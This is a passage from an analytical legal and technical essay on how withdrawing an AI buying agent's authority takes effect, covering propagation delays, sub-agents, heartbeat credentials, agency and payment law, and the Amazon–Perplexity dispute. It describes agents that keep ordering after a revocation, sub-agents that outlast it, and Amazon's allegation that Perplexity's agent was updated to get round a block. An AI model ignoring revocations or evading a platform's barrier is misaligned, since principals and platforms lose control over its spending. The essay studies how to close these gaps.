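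Santos-Grueiro found similar gaps in experiments on real software. In Kafka, a system companies use to pass messages between programs, Santos-Grueiro paused a request just after it passed its permission check, then removed the permission on every server in the test. When the request resumed, Kafka still stored its message. Santos-Grueiro's first model did not cover this case because it treated the work as finished once all the servers had applied the change. In NATS, another messaging system, a program that had already collected a message could still act on it even when the queue showed nothing stored or pending.

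A gate fixed the Kafka problem by blocking new requests under the old permission and waiting for earlier ones to finish before reporting success. It did not delay unrelated requests, but Santos-Grueiro tested it on only one version of Kafka and one kind of write.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied revocations that get lost between systems. They set up eight gateways, programs that check each tool call before letting it through, and two relay servers to pass revocations to four gateways each. Both relays acknowledged and stored a revocation, so the sender would have seen two successful deliveries, but the researchers had blocked the path from one relay to its gateways. In every round, those four gateways let through all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so that share can't be used to estimate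 how often such faults happen.

Another test used an AI agent, built on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, that chose its own next step. When the revocation reached the gateways, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it reached only the relays, the agent made 145 changes to files and databases after its permission was revoked.

### A sub-agent with two sources of authority

Passing a revocation down to every sub-agent can stop work that somebody else still wants. Suppose the distributor's warehouse manager has separately given the sub-agent permission to buy. If the owner withdraws the AI agent's permission, the sub-agent loses one source of authority but keeps the other, much like the shared remote program in Zhu and Wang's example.

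Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a general rule. They draw the permissions as a network, with arrows from each party to those it has authorised. Withdrawing one permission removes one arrow, and the agents that should stop are those that no longer have any route back to an original source of authority:

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here *G* is the network, *e* is the withdrawn permission, and "reach" means all the agents that have such a route. The backslash means "leaving out", so *T* contains the agents that had a route before the withdrawal and have none after it.

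Simpler methods can stop too much or too little. A system that stops everything below the withdrawn permission would stop the sub-agent, and anything the sub-agent had appointed, despite the manager's permission. A system that searches only the distributor's own records might miss a program that the sub-agent had authorised at a delivery company.

If the owner removes the AI agent's permission and the manager's together, the sub-agent should stop. But a system that checks each removal separately, against the network as it was before either one, might leave the sub-agent running because each check would find the other permission still in place.

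The researchers tested VERA on records from LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 320 cases, an agent had lost one source of authority and kept another. VERA preserved the agent in all of these cases, while the method that stops everything downstream would have stopped it. This result follows from the definition, so it mainly confirms that the software works. The more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations included an agent with more than one source of authority, although the sample is small and not a survey of systems in use.

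VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough. A company that requires both the owner and the manager to approve a purchase needs a different rule, because losing either approval should stop the purchase. VERA also doesn't specify how anyone learns of a revocation.

If the sub-agent began an order under the AI agent's permission and that permission is then revoked, Zhu and Wang would let the order continue only after a fresh decision moves it, without enlarging it, to the manager's still-valid permission. Otherwise anyone could continue a revoked order by pointing to a permission that nobody had used for it.

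Under the rule on changed circumstances in section 3.09(2), a sub-agent might have to stop even where the network still shows a valid permission. If the owner revoked the AI agent's permission because it kept choosing bad flour, the manager's permission is probably unaffected. If he revoked it because the warehouse is closing, a human sub-agent who knew that should stop buying under either permission. The network's arrows are the same in both cases because they don't record the owner's reason, so he needs to withdraw both permissions if he wants all the buying to stop.

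### Credentials that need constant renewal

A revocation can't stop a sub-agent until it reaches the sub-agent or the services the sub-agent uses. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) proposes a credential that stops working unless the parent agent keeps renewing it, so a missed renewal has the same effect as a revocation.

The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds and sends it to its sub-agents. A sub-agent has to include a recent heartbeat each time it identifies itself to a service. The service checks the signature with a key it has saved, and rejects any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old by its own clock. It doesn't need to contact anyone. The longest a sub-agent can continue after the heartbeats stop is

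maximum age of a heartbeat + interval between heartbeats + clock error

which comes to 40 seconds at these settings if the clocks agree. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

In another test, Deochake had five workers running on GPT-4o-mini make repeated tool calls, then shut down the program that had started them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the roughly 45 seconds before the measurement ended, and could have continued for most of the hour. With heartbeats, set to a shorter limit of 20 seconds, they made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds and then no more. The workers made roughly four calls a second in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how long their credentials lasted.

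With this method, a service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow will accept old heartbeats for up to 70 seconds. Services also can't tell a lost heartbeat from a revocation, so a network fault can stop sub-agents that nobody meant to stop. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, because a sub-agent had to miss several heartbeats in a row before it was refused, but a long break in the connection would stop all the sub-agents.

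For the distributor, much depends on who sends the heartbeats. If the AI agent sends them, it may stop ordering when it reads the owner's message but keep signing heartbeats for its sub-agent. It would be safer for the owner's system to send them. Every supplier would also have to check the heartbeats. Deochake suggests giving the underlying tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats are supposed to limit their use. A supplier that checked only the expiry time would then accept the sub-agent's orders for the rest of the day.

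Offline sub-agents are a good test of these methods. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that a program that was offline during a revocation can come back later and present a permission it had saved. A stop message sent at 10:00:00 might never reach it. A heartbeat check or a barrier would catch it at its next order, because both work at the service, not at the sub-agent.

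### The sub-agent's 30 orders

Whether the 30 orders were placed with actual authority depends on who runs the sub-agent. Section 3.15 defines a sub-agent as a person, so the program doesn't qualify. If both programs are the distributor's tools, the orders are the distributor's own acts. If the provider runs both programs as the distributor's legal agent, the orders' authority depends on when the provider had notice.

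The result changes if the provider hired a second company to run the sub-agent. That company is a person, and it can be a sub-agent in law if the provider had authority to appoint one. Nobody told it about the revocation, so on the notice reading it had actual authority for all 30 orders and did nothing wrong. The provider would be responsible to the distributor for what the second company did, and for failing to pass on the message. An owner who thinks he has hired one company may not know that the other exists. (The suppliers can probably hold the distributor to the orders in every version.)

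The number of orders that go through depends on the design. In the middle column below, the sub-agent places each order itself. In the last column, the sub-agent left 30 timed jobs with a scheduling service at 9:55. The service checked the sub-agent's permission when it accepted the jobs, and it places the orders through its own connection to the suppliers.

| Measure | Orders placed one by one | Orders left with a scheduling service |
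|---|---|---|
| None | 30 ($12,000) | 30 ($12,000) |
| Sub-agent's token can't outlast the AI agent's | 15 ($6,000) | 30 ($12,000) |
| AI agent tells the sub-agent to stop at 10:02:00 | About 2 ($800) | 30, unless the sub-agent also cancels the jobs |
| AI agent's heartbeats stop at 10:02:00 | 2 or 3 (up to $1,200) | 30 ($12,000) |
| Owner's heartbeats stop at 10:00:00 | 0 or 1 (up to $400) | 30 ($12,000) |
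| Barriers at the scheduling service and every supplier by 10:00:30 | 0 or 1 (up to $400) | 0 or 1 (up to $400) |

For orders placed one by one, the cheapest good measure is to have the AI agent forward the revocation message to its sub-agents. This saves about $11,200 and needs no new standards or help from the suppliers. It depends on the agent reading the message, obeying it and having a record of every sub-agent it appointed.

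The case in the last column is much harder to handle, because the sub-agent has finished its part before the owner changes his mind. A small distributor may not be able to arrange barriers at every supplier. It could instead require its AI agents to use only scheduling services that let the owner list and cancel pending jobs himself. He could then cancel all 30 from his own account at 10:00:00.

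## Who bears the loss under present law?

If the owner doesn't cancel the 30 scheduled jobs in time, $12,000 worth of flour arrives and somebody has to pay for it. When a human buyer places an order with actual or apparent authority, the supplier can claim the price from the distributor. The distributor can then try to recover its loss from the buyer, but only if she did something wrong.

If an owner's letter revoking his buying agent's authority is lost in the post, he pays for what she bought and has no claim against her, because an agent without notice of the revocation normally did nothing wrong. If she read the letter and kept buying, he can claim his loss from her.

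His loss is usually less than the price. Higgins, discussing principals who have become insane, would reduce what the agent owes by any benefit the principal got from the deal, and the ordinary rules on damages support a similar reduction. Suppose the buyer reads the message at 10:02:00 and places another 65 orders, worth $26,000. If the distributor can resell each $400 lot for $340, it loses $60 a lot, so its claim against her is for $3,900.

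Sometimes the buyer has neither kind of authority. The distributor then owes the supplier nothing, and the supplier may claim from the buyer herself.

### Promising an authority one doesn't have

That claim dates from *Collen v Wright* (1857). According to Reynolds in *Breach of Warranty of Authority in Modern Times*, a land agent signed a farm lease for an owner who had not authorised him to. The owner refused to go through with it, and the court held the agent liable to the would-be tenant, whether or not the agent had been careless.

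Mr Justice Willes explained this as a contract. Anyone who claims to contract as an agent implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so, and the other side gives something in return by entering into the deal. Lawyers call this promise the warranty of authority. An agent who lacks authority breaks the promise even if he sincerely believes he has authority.

Higgins points out that "authority" here must mean power to bind the principal. If the land agent had apparent authority, the tenant could have enforced the lease against the owner and would have had no reason to sue the agent. The warranty therefore matters only when the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority.

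The English Court of Appeal applied the rule to a blameless agent in *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910). Toynbee, facing a defamation claim, hired the solicitors Wontner & Sons and told his opponent's solicitors that he had. He became insane before the action began. Wontner & Sons, who didn't know, accepted the writ, entered an appearance and filed a defence. When they learned of his insanity, they told the other side. The court struck out everything done in Toynbee's name, which left his opponent with wasted legal costs. A court official and then a judge refused to make the solicitors pay those costs, but the Court of Appeal ordered them to.

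Toynbee's opponent could not have recovered the costs from him. Higgins explains that, under the court rules of the time, proceedings against a person of unsound mind were void until the court appointed a guardian to conduct them. Toynbee could not have defended the action himself, so in Higgins's view nobody could have bound him by defending it for him.

One of the three judges, Vaughan Williams, agreed with the result "reluctantly, and not without doubt". His unease is understandable, because a solicitor who acts for a client without authority is liable even if he took every care, whereas he is liable for bad advice only if he was negligent. Reynolds quotes an Australian judge who called *Collen v Wright* a "curious island", and asks whether its rule should survive. The rule might have ended in 1889, when the House of Lords held that a false statement made honestly, however carelessly,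 isn't deceit, but it survived because it rested on a contract.

The facts of *Yonge* give it some support. Professional etiquette prevented the opponent's solicitors from contacting Toynbee directly, so they had to rely on Wontner & Sons, who could at least have asked to see their client. But a firm that had seen him the previous day would have been just as liable.

Later law has softened the position of agents like these, though mostly on minor points. ICLR's *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014) reports the case of Diann Blankley, who suffered brain damage in hospital and sued. She recovered her mental capacity in 2005, signed a fee agreement with her solicitors, and lost capacity again in 2007. The hospital trust argued that this had ended the agreement, so it needn't pay her costs for later work. Mr Justice Phillips accepted that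 incapacity ended the solicitors' actual authority, but held that it did not end the contract under which they worked. The decision protects a solicitor's fees but does not change the law on warranty of authority.

The AI agent's authority to buy is separate from the subscription contract, so the distributor's owner can revoke that authority without cancelling the subscription. The distributor still owes its monthly fee, and the provider must still do whatever it promised about handling stop messages.

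In the United States, section 6.10 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement keeps the strict rule, with three exceptions. The agent isn't liable if the principal later ratifies the deal, if she told the third party that she gave no warranty, or if the third party knew that she lacked actual authority. Her innocence is not a defense. But few innocent agents will breach the warranty under the Restatement's notice rules, because an agent for an individual who dies or loses capacity now keeps her authority until she has the required notice. Wontner & Sons would probably not have been liable under these rules, unless the court's own rules still made their work void.

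### When the agent is software

An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so a warranty claim needs another defendant.

If the program is the distributor's tool, its orders are the distributor's own acts. The supplier can sue for the price, so it usually has no further loss to claim. The exception is an order like the one for the $40,000 oven, which the supplier should have asked about before shipping. It may then have no enforceable sale and no agent to sue for having promised that the order was valid.

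The provider is a legal person, so section 6.10 can apply to it if it has agreed to do the buying. Suppose the supplier ships the oven, the distributor successfully disowns the order, and the supplier resells the oven for $34,000, losing $6,000 on the bargain. The supplier has a reasonable claim against the provider for the $6,000, because the exception covers a third party that *knew* the agent lacked authority, and this supplier was merely careless.

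That claim could fail if the provider never held itself out as acting for anybody. The order arrived in the distributor's name through the distributor's account, and the supplier may not have heard of the provider until the dispute began, so it is hard to say that the supplier relied on the provider's promise. The provider could also defeat the claim by disclaiming the warranty, but it would have to tell the suppliers, because a clause in its contract with the distributor is not notice to anyone else.

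The warranty would make no difference to the ordinary $400 orders, because the suppliers can hold the distributor to them. The important dispute over those orders is therefore between the distributor and its provider.

### What the distributor can recover from its provider

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, places most of the legal risk in disputes between a customer and the company whose AI agent spent the customer's money. Statutes deal fairly clearly with disputes between a customer and its bank, but not with these. Courts will have to decide them case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

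The contract is the first place to look. Goodwin advises providers to let users withdraw an agent's authority easily, and to build systems that apply the change before the next transaction. If the distributor's provider had promised to apply changes that quickly, the message that arrived at 10:00:05 should have stopped the order at 10:00:14. The nine orders from 10:00:14 to 10:01:50 would then breach the contract, and the distributor could claim $540, at $60 a lot.

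Without such a promise, the distributor has to argue that the contract implied one, perhaps as part of a duty to provide the service with reasonable care. This argument is decent if the program read the message but did not act on it, and weaker if the program read its messages between batches, as the documentation described.

Software contracts also commonly cap the provider's liability, often at a year's fees. A distributor that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 under such a cap. If both programs kept ordering until their tokens expired, the distributor would lose $6,240 on the 104 orders placed after the message arrived. Even if it won on every point, it would still bear $3,840 of that loss.

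The distributor might try to avoid the cap by suing in negligence, but it would face what American lawyers call the economic loss rule. Courts generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as the cost of unwanted flour, where nobody was injured and nothing was damaged. They make exceptions, including one for careless statements on which someone relied, which is how the passenger won in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The distributor could use that exception if the provider's dashboard showed "all purchasing stopped" while the sub-agent was still buying, but could hardly use it if the provider had said nothing.

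Product liability is even less promising. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, but the harm normally has to be an injury or damage to other property. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, lost data and damage to property that isn't used solely for business. A claim could therefore arise if a defective AI agent overheated somebody's house, but not if it bought too much flour for a company.

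The suppliers' contracts may also affect who bears the loss. Goodwin notes that large merchants can make an AI agent's provider accept the risk of disputed orders, while small ones seldom have the bargaining power. A national flour mill might get such a term, but the distributor's smaller suppliers would have to rely on the general law.

### Debit payments and Regulation E

The distributor's arguments so far concern whether it owes the price. Separate law determines whether a customer can get money back from the bank after a payment has gone out.

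In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, govern payments from consumers' bank accounts. These rules don't cover the distributor's business account, so suppose the owner also has an AI agent at home. He gave its provider his personal debit card details, and it shops at the same improbable rate of $400 every 12 seconds. At 10:00:00 he sends it a message to stop, which it never reads.

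Under the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the "access device", the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised unless the consumer has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, an access device includes a card, a PIN or "other means" that a consumer may use to start a transfer.

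The owner's message to his AI agent therefore doesn't change his position with the bank. If he doesn't call the bank until noon, all 75 payments count as authorised and he bears the full $30,000 loss. If he calls at 10:00:20, only the payments at 10:00:02 and 10:00:14 count as authorised, and he can dispute the other 73, worth $29,200. If he keeps the goods, though, the bank could argue that he benefited from the payments.

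The rule on when a bank has notice favors consumers. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer gives notice by taking the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, whether or not any particular employee receives the information. Written notice counts when the consumer mails it, whereas under the Restatement a letter to an agent has no effect until it arrives. Section 1005.6 limits liability and doesn't expressly mention withdrawing a helper's permission, but a court would have little reason to create a different test for that.

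The law protects a consumer much better from the start against a thief who steals his card than against a program he has told to stop, which could cost him $30,000. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, another law firm's analysis, gives $500 as the usual limit on a consumer's liability for unauthorised debit payments, provided he gives the bank adequate notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* adds that a bank can't impose even that liability unless it has first given the consumer certain disclosures, including whom to contact.

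### Is an AI agent a "person" with the card?

The exception applies to transfers by a "person" to whom the consumer gave the access device. In the text that Lexaris reproduces, Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and an AI agent is neither.

If a provider runs the AI agent and holds the card details, the provider is the most likely candidate, because a company is an organisation. It shouldn't matter whether the model can read the details. Meta, for example, says its shopping assistant Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The details go into secure storage, where the AI agent can use them without seeing them, but users have still given them to Meta. On this reading, the owner should tell his bank that transfers by the provider are no longer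 authorised, and should name the company instead of just saying "my AI".

Suppose instead that the owner runs the program on his own laptop and no company holds his card details. The definition requires a transfer by a person *other than the consumer*, and no other person is involved here. The payments look like his own, so telling the bank that he no longer authorises "transfers by the program" may not make any of them unauthorised. To stop them, he would have to get the bank to block the card.

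Payment networks have begun to issue tokens that are tied to a particular AI agent and that the consumer can't use to pay for anything himself. He could argue that such a token isn't an access device, because the regulation describes an access device as something a consumer may use. The exception would then not apply, and under the ordinary test he would only have to show that the provider had lost its actual authority. Notice to the provider would be enough for that. The bank would reply that he set up the token and that it is one more means of reaching his account. The bank's argument is probably stronger, because otherwise the bank would bear the loss from a revocation that nobody had told it about.

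Goodwin regards it as largely settled that a customer who lets a person or an AI agent use his payment details bears the resulting payments, unless the bank had been told that he had withdrawn permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. That is a sensible forecast for AI agents that a company runs, but it is harder to support from the regulation's wording for software that runs on the consumer's own machine.

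### Credit cards and business transfers

Credit cards come under a different statute, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's liability for "unauthorized" use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The limit may therefore not protect a cardholder who has privately told an agent to stop, because the agent's apparent authority can outlast that instruction.

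*Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc* (Newman, 1991), a federal appeal, concerned a company's card for buying aircraft fuel. Towers let the chief pilot of its leased jet use the card, at least for flights carrying its own executives. He also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights, which Towers said he had no permission to do. The court held Towers liable for all of it, because airport fuel sellers saw a pilot with the right card for the right aircraft and could not know which flights he was allowed to fuel. Telling the card issuer about the limit did not by itself free Towers from liability, because it did not change what the sellers could see.

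The credit card rule is nearly the opposite of Regulation E's rule for debit cards. Under Regulation E, once a consumer tells his bank that a helper may no longer use his debit card, the helper's later transfers are unauthorised. A cardholder who says the same about a credit card may still be liable while the card works, so he needs to cancel it.

The reasoning in *Towers* fits today's online payments less well. A seller now normally asks the issuer to approve each purchase and relies on the answer. An issuer that knows the cardholder has withdrawn an AI agent's permission can refuse the next request within seconds, so the argument that notice to the issuer can't reach the seller is much weaker. A court might still follow *Towers*, but a cardholder whose issuer kept approving a particular agent's token after he asked for it to be blocked would have a good argument that his case is different.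 The issuer would also have to prove that the cardholder was liable, because Congress put that burden on issuers, as the D.C. Circuit (2004) noted in a dispute over an American Express account.

If the cardholder gets a refund, the issuer often passes the loss on. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, card networks let the issuer reclaim the money through a chargeback, and the seller bears the loss unless it can show that the cardholder authorised the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to supply that proof through two signed records, one setting out the user's instructions to the AI agent and the other confirming the particular purchase. These records would help a seller show that the owner asked for flour at 9:00, but not whether he had changed his mind by 10:01:50, unless somebody also checked for a revocation.

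If the distributor, a business, pays by bank transfer instead, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs the payment. Goodwin explains that if a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The distributor can cancel a payment order only if its message reaches the bank in time for the bank to act before accepting the order.

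| How the AI agent pays | If the owner tells only the AI agent | If he also tells the bank or card issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Debit from a consumer's account | Payments still count as authorised | Later payments by the person he names are unauthorised |
| Credit card | Payments usually count as authorised while apparent authority lasts | May not be enough under *Towers*, unless he cancels the card |
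| Transfer from a business account | Payments bind the business if the bank followed the agreed procedure | Stops payments the bank has not yet accepted, if it has time to act |

Getting a payment back through a chargeback doesn't cancel the sale. If the AI agent had apparent authority for an order at 10:01:50, the distributor still owes the supplier $400 under the contract, and the supplier could sue for it.

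### When a platform withdraws its permission

An AI shopping agent needs the shopper's permission to buy and may also need the shop's permission to use its site. The shop can withdraw its permission while the shopper still wants the agent to continue. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been litigating over this since November 2025.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. In its complaint, as reported by PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says it told Perplexity that the assistant was not permitted in its store, and put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. It alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round the barrier. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal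 anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

In March 2026 a federal district court sided with Amazon and blocked Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from the site (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online commentary, explains that the judge distinguished a user's consent from a platform's authorisation. A shopper could let the assistant into her account, but Perplexity lost its right to use the account when Amazon revoked its permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

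On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction against Perplexity's shopping assistant. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court understood that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets navigation instructions back. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person. The court held that the assistant was a tool and that the user was therefore the person accessing Amazon's computers. Because Perplexity had not accessed those computers, the court did not have to decide whether Amazon's revocation had overridden the user's consent.

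This decision supports the view that an AI agent's orders are its user's own acts, but it concerns hacking statutes. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) quotes the court's warning: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The firm also stresses that the result depended on how Perplexity had built its product. The distributor's AI agent runs on its provider's servers and contacts suppliers directly, so a supplier that had banned it would have a stronger argument that the provider, rather than the distributor, was accessing its systems.

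The court left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) likewise states that the ruling doesn't protect AI companies from contract, tort or intellectual property claims.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that the servers did more than the judges understood, it could reopen the argument about who accessed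 what.

Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions of use they had agreed to. Both moves relied on contract. Because the shopper accepted those conditions, she could lose her account over what her AI agent does.

A platform's revocation has less effect on who pays for the goods. Suppose one of the distributor's suppliers announces at 9:00 that it will no longer take orders from AI agents, but its system keeps accepting the agent's token. The owner still wants flour, so the agent still has his authority and the distributor owes the price. The supplier can refuse the next order, but it would struggle to disown those its system has already accepted. If it has been paid in full, it would also struggle to show any loss.

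### The distributor's bill

The table assumes that the suppliers bill the distributor on account, so card rules don't apply, and that each $400 lot resells for $340. It also assumes that the AI agent read the owner's message at 10:02:00 and carried on until its token expired. The contract caps any claim against the provider.

| Orders | Price (loss after resale) | Who pays the supplier? | Can the distributor recover from a provider that only supplies software? | Can it recover from a provider that agreed to do the buying? |
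|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent, from 10:00:00 to 10:00:05 | $400 ($60) | Distributor | No | No, the message had not arrived |
| AI agent, from 10:00:05 to 10:02:00 | $3,600 ($540) | Distributor | Only if the contract required a faster stop | Yes if receipt ended its authority, probably not if reading did |
| AI agent, from 10:02:00 to 10:15:00 | $26,000 ($3,900) | Distributor | Probably, if the contract required the software to obey a stop message | Yes |
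| Sub-agent, from 10:00:00 to 10:30:00 | $12,000 ($1,800) | Distributor | Probably not, unless the contract required stop messages to reach sub-agents | Mostly yes, if the provider should have passed the message on |
| AI agent, by email at 12:05:00, after the owner's notice | $400 (none for the distributor) | Nobody, so the supplier bears any loss | Nothing to recover | Nothing to recover, and the supplier has no warranty claim because it knew |

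## Which rule should govern acts done in the gap?

Most of the loss in that table stays with the distributor, under rules that courts developed for people who place a few orders a day. A legislature could choose a different rule for software, and so could the lawyers who draft the distributor's contract with its provider, but either would have to decide when a revocation takes effect. The running example has four candidates: 10:00:00, when the owner sends his message; 10:00:05, when it reaches the provider's system; 10:02:00, when the AI agent finishes processing it; and 10:15:00, when the agent's token stops working.

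### Four possible moments

Suppose the provider has agreed to do the buying and must cover the distributor's loss of $60 on each order its AI agent places without authority.

| Revocation takes effect when | Provider's bill if the agent reads the message at 10:02:00 and stops | Provider's bill if the agent never reads it | Who gains from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sends it | $600 (10 orders) | $4,500 (75 orders) | Owners who don't check that their messages arrive |
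| It reaches the provider's system | $540 (9 orders) | $4,440 (74 orders) | Providers that check often, or that stop before verifying the sender |
| The agent has processed it | Nothing | Nothing | Providers whose agents seldom check |
| The token stops working | Nothing | Nothing | Providers that issue long-lived tokens |

The case for counting from the moment of sending is that an agent's authority rests on the principal's consent, and the owner has stopped consenting by 10:00:00. But nobody can obey a message that hasn't arrived. If a fault in the distributor's email delayed it by ten minutes, the provider would pay for 50 extra orders, a $3,000 loss it could not have prevented. The owner would also have no reason to choose a faster route. He might even prefer a slow one, because he could watch the price of flour while the message travelled and approve the orders after all if the price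 rose.

If revocation takes effect when the message arrives, each company bears the delay it controls. Liu and colleagues argue that revocation is not complete at receipt, and their blocked relay shows that a message can arrive at a company's server without ever reaching the program that spends the money. An owner therefore has good reason not to relax when he gets an acknowledgement, but he shouldn't bear the loss, because the provider runs the relay. A more serious objection is that a provider liable from the instant of arrival will want to stop the agent before verifying the message, so a competitor could halt the distributor's purchasing with a forged one. Allowing the provider a few seconds to verify the sender before it becomes liable would mostly solve this problem.

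A processing test lets the agent finish what it is doing, and it seems fairer because software can't act on a message it hasn't read. But it favours a provider whose agent seldom checks its messages. An agent with a renewable token that checked its queue once an hour could place up to 300 orders after a revocation, and its provider would owe nothing. A rival provider whose agent checked before every order would gain no legal advantage from the extra checks.

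A supplier can't see the owner's outbox or the provider's queue, but it does find out when a token fails. Token failure is therefore a sensible starting point for deciding which orders the distributor has to honour. It makes little sense as the rule between the distributor and its provider, because the owner's message would have no effect, and a provider that issued one-year tokens could keep its authority for a year.

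### The cheapest precaution

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between rules like these in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should generally put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take a precaution if it costs less than the losses it prevents, but not if it costs more.

The owner could have cancelled the token as well as sending his message, and he could have written to the suppliers at 10:00 instead of noon. Both steps would have taken only a few minutes. But his AI agent places five orders a minute, so if he spent four minutes finding the right web page and writing the emails, 20 orders would have gone out in that time.

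The provider could have prevented nine of the ten orders by having its program check the queue before each one, and it could have issued tokens that expired sooner in case the agent never read the message. It also knows that the sub-agent exists, and the owner may not. The distributor, as deployer, had an easier precaution only if it had turned off immediate delivery itself.

The suppliers could have queried the token's status, but that would have helped only if the owner had cancelled it.

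Suppliers may also be able to undo an order more cheaply than the distributor can. A mill that hasn't shipped the flour can put it back into stock for almost nothing, whereas the distributor loses $60 by taking delivery and reselling it. This favors letting the distributor cancel unshipped orders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for caution about such "rollbacks". Merchants may find it hard to predict demand if customers undo orders at very different rates. Easy rollbacks also give developers less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents, because somebody else pays for the failures. The paper suggests insurance with premiums or deductibles. A cancellation fee of perhaps $10 per lot would work similarly, since the distributor would still lose something each time.

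Calabresi's test is weak here because some precautions only work together. To prevent a loss, the owner has to cancel the token and the supplier has to check it. If the law puts the whole loss on suppliers, owners may stop cancelling tokens. A supplier should therefore bear a loss only if the owner had already cancelled the token.

The distributor and the provider can also agree on their own rule by contract, and the provider will charge for any risk it accepts. The legal default matters most to small customers, who take the standard terms, and to suppliers, who have no contract with the provider.

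### How speed changes the answer

Suppose a check costs *c*, each unwanted order costs *L*, and *p* is the chance that a revocation arrives between one order and the next. If somebody checks before every *k*th order, and the agent stops as soon as a check finds a revocation, the average cost per order is

*c*/*k* + *pL*(*k* − 1)/2

The first part is the cost of checking. The second is the expected loss, because on average (*k* − 1)/2 orders go through between the revocation and the next check. The total is lowest when *k* is about √(2*c*/*pL*), and checking before every order is best whenever *c* is less than *pL*.

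Suppose the owner revokes once in every 100 hours of operation. At one order every 12 seconds, *p* is 1 in 30,000 and *pL* is 0.2 cents, so a check before every order is worth making if it costs less than 0.2 cents. The table compares an automatic check costing 0.1 cents with a phone call costing $1 of somebody's time.

| Agent's pace | Loss per minute of delay | Best use of the automatic check | Best use of the phone call |
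|---|---|---|---|
| One order an hour | $1 | Before every order | Before every second order |
| One order every 12 seconds | $300 | Before every order | Before about every 32nd order |
| One order a second | $3,600 | Before every third or fourth order | Before about every 110th order |

When a human buyer places one order an hour, a phone call works well, and the owner is the natural person to make it. The AI agent orders so quickly that even with well-timed phone calls, 15 or 16 orders would go through after each revocation, a loss of about $930. The automatic check would stop all of them. As the agent gets faster, the loss should therefore move from people who give notice by hand to companies that can automate the check.

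The price of the check matters as much as its speed. If suppliers had to pay 10 cents per query, they would do best to check before every tenth order, and four or five unwanted orders would go through after each revocation. It would then be better for the provider to check its own queue, although that wouldn't help if the agent ignored what it read.

### Should a public register count as notice?

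If checking is easy enough, the law could treat suppliers as knowing whatever a check would have revealed. Land law already works this way in many places, where a house buyer generally takes the house subject to a properly registered mortgage even if he never looked at the register. Agency law has been more cautious, and Williston's rule required direct notice to anyone who had dealt with the agent before.

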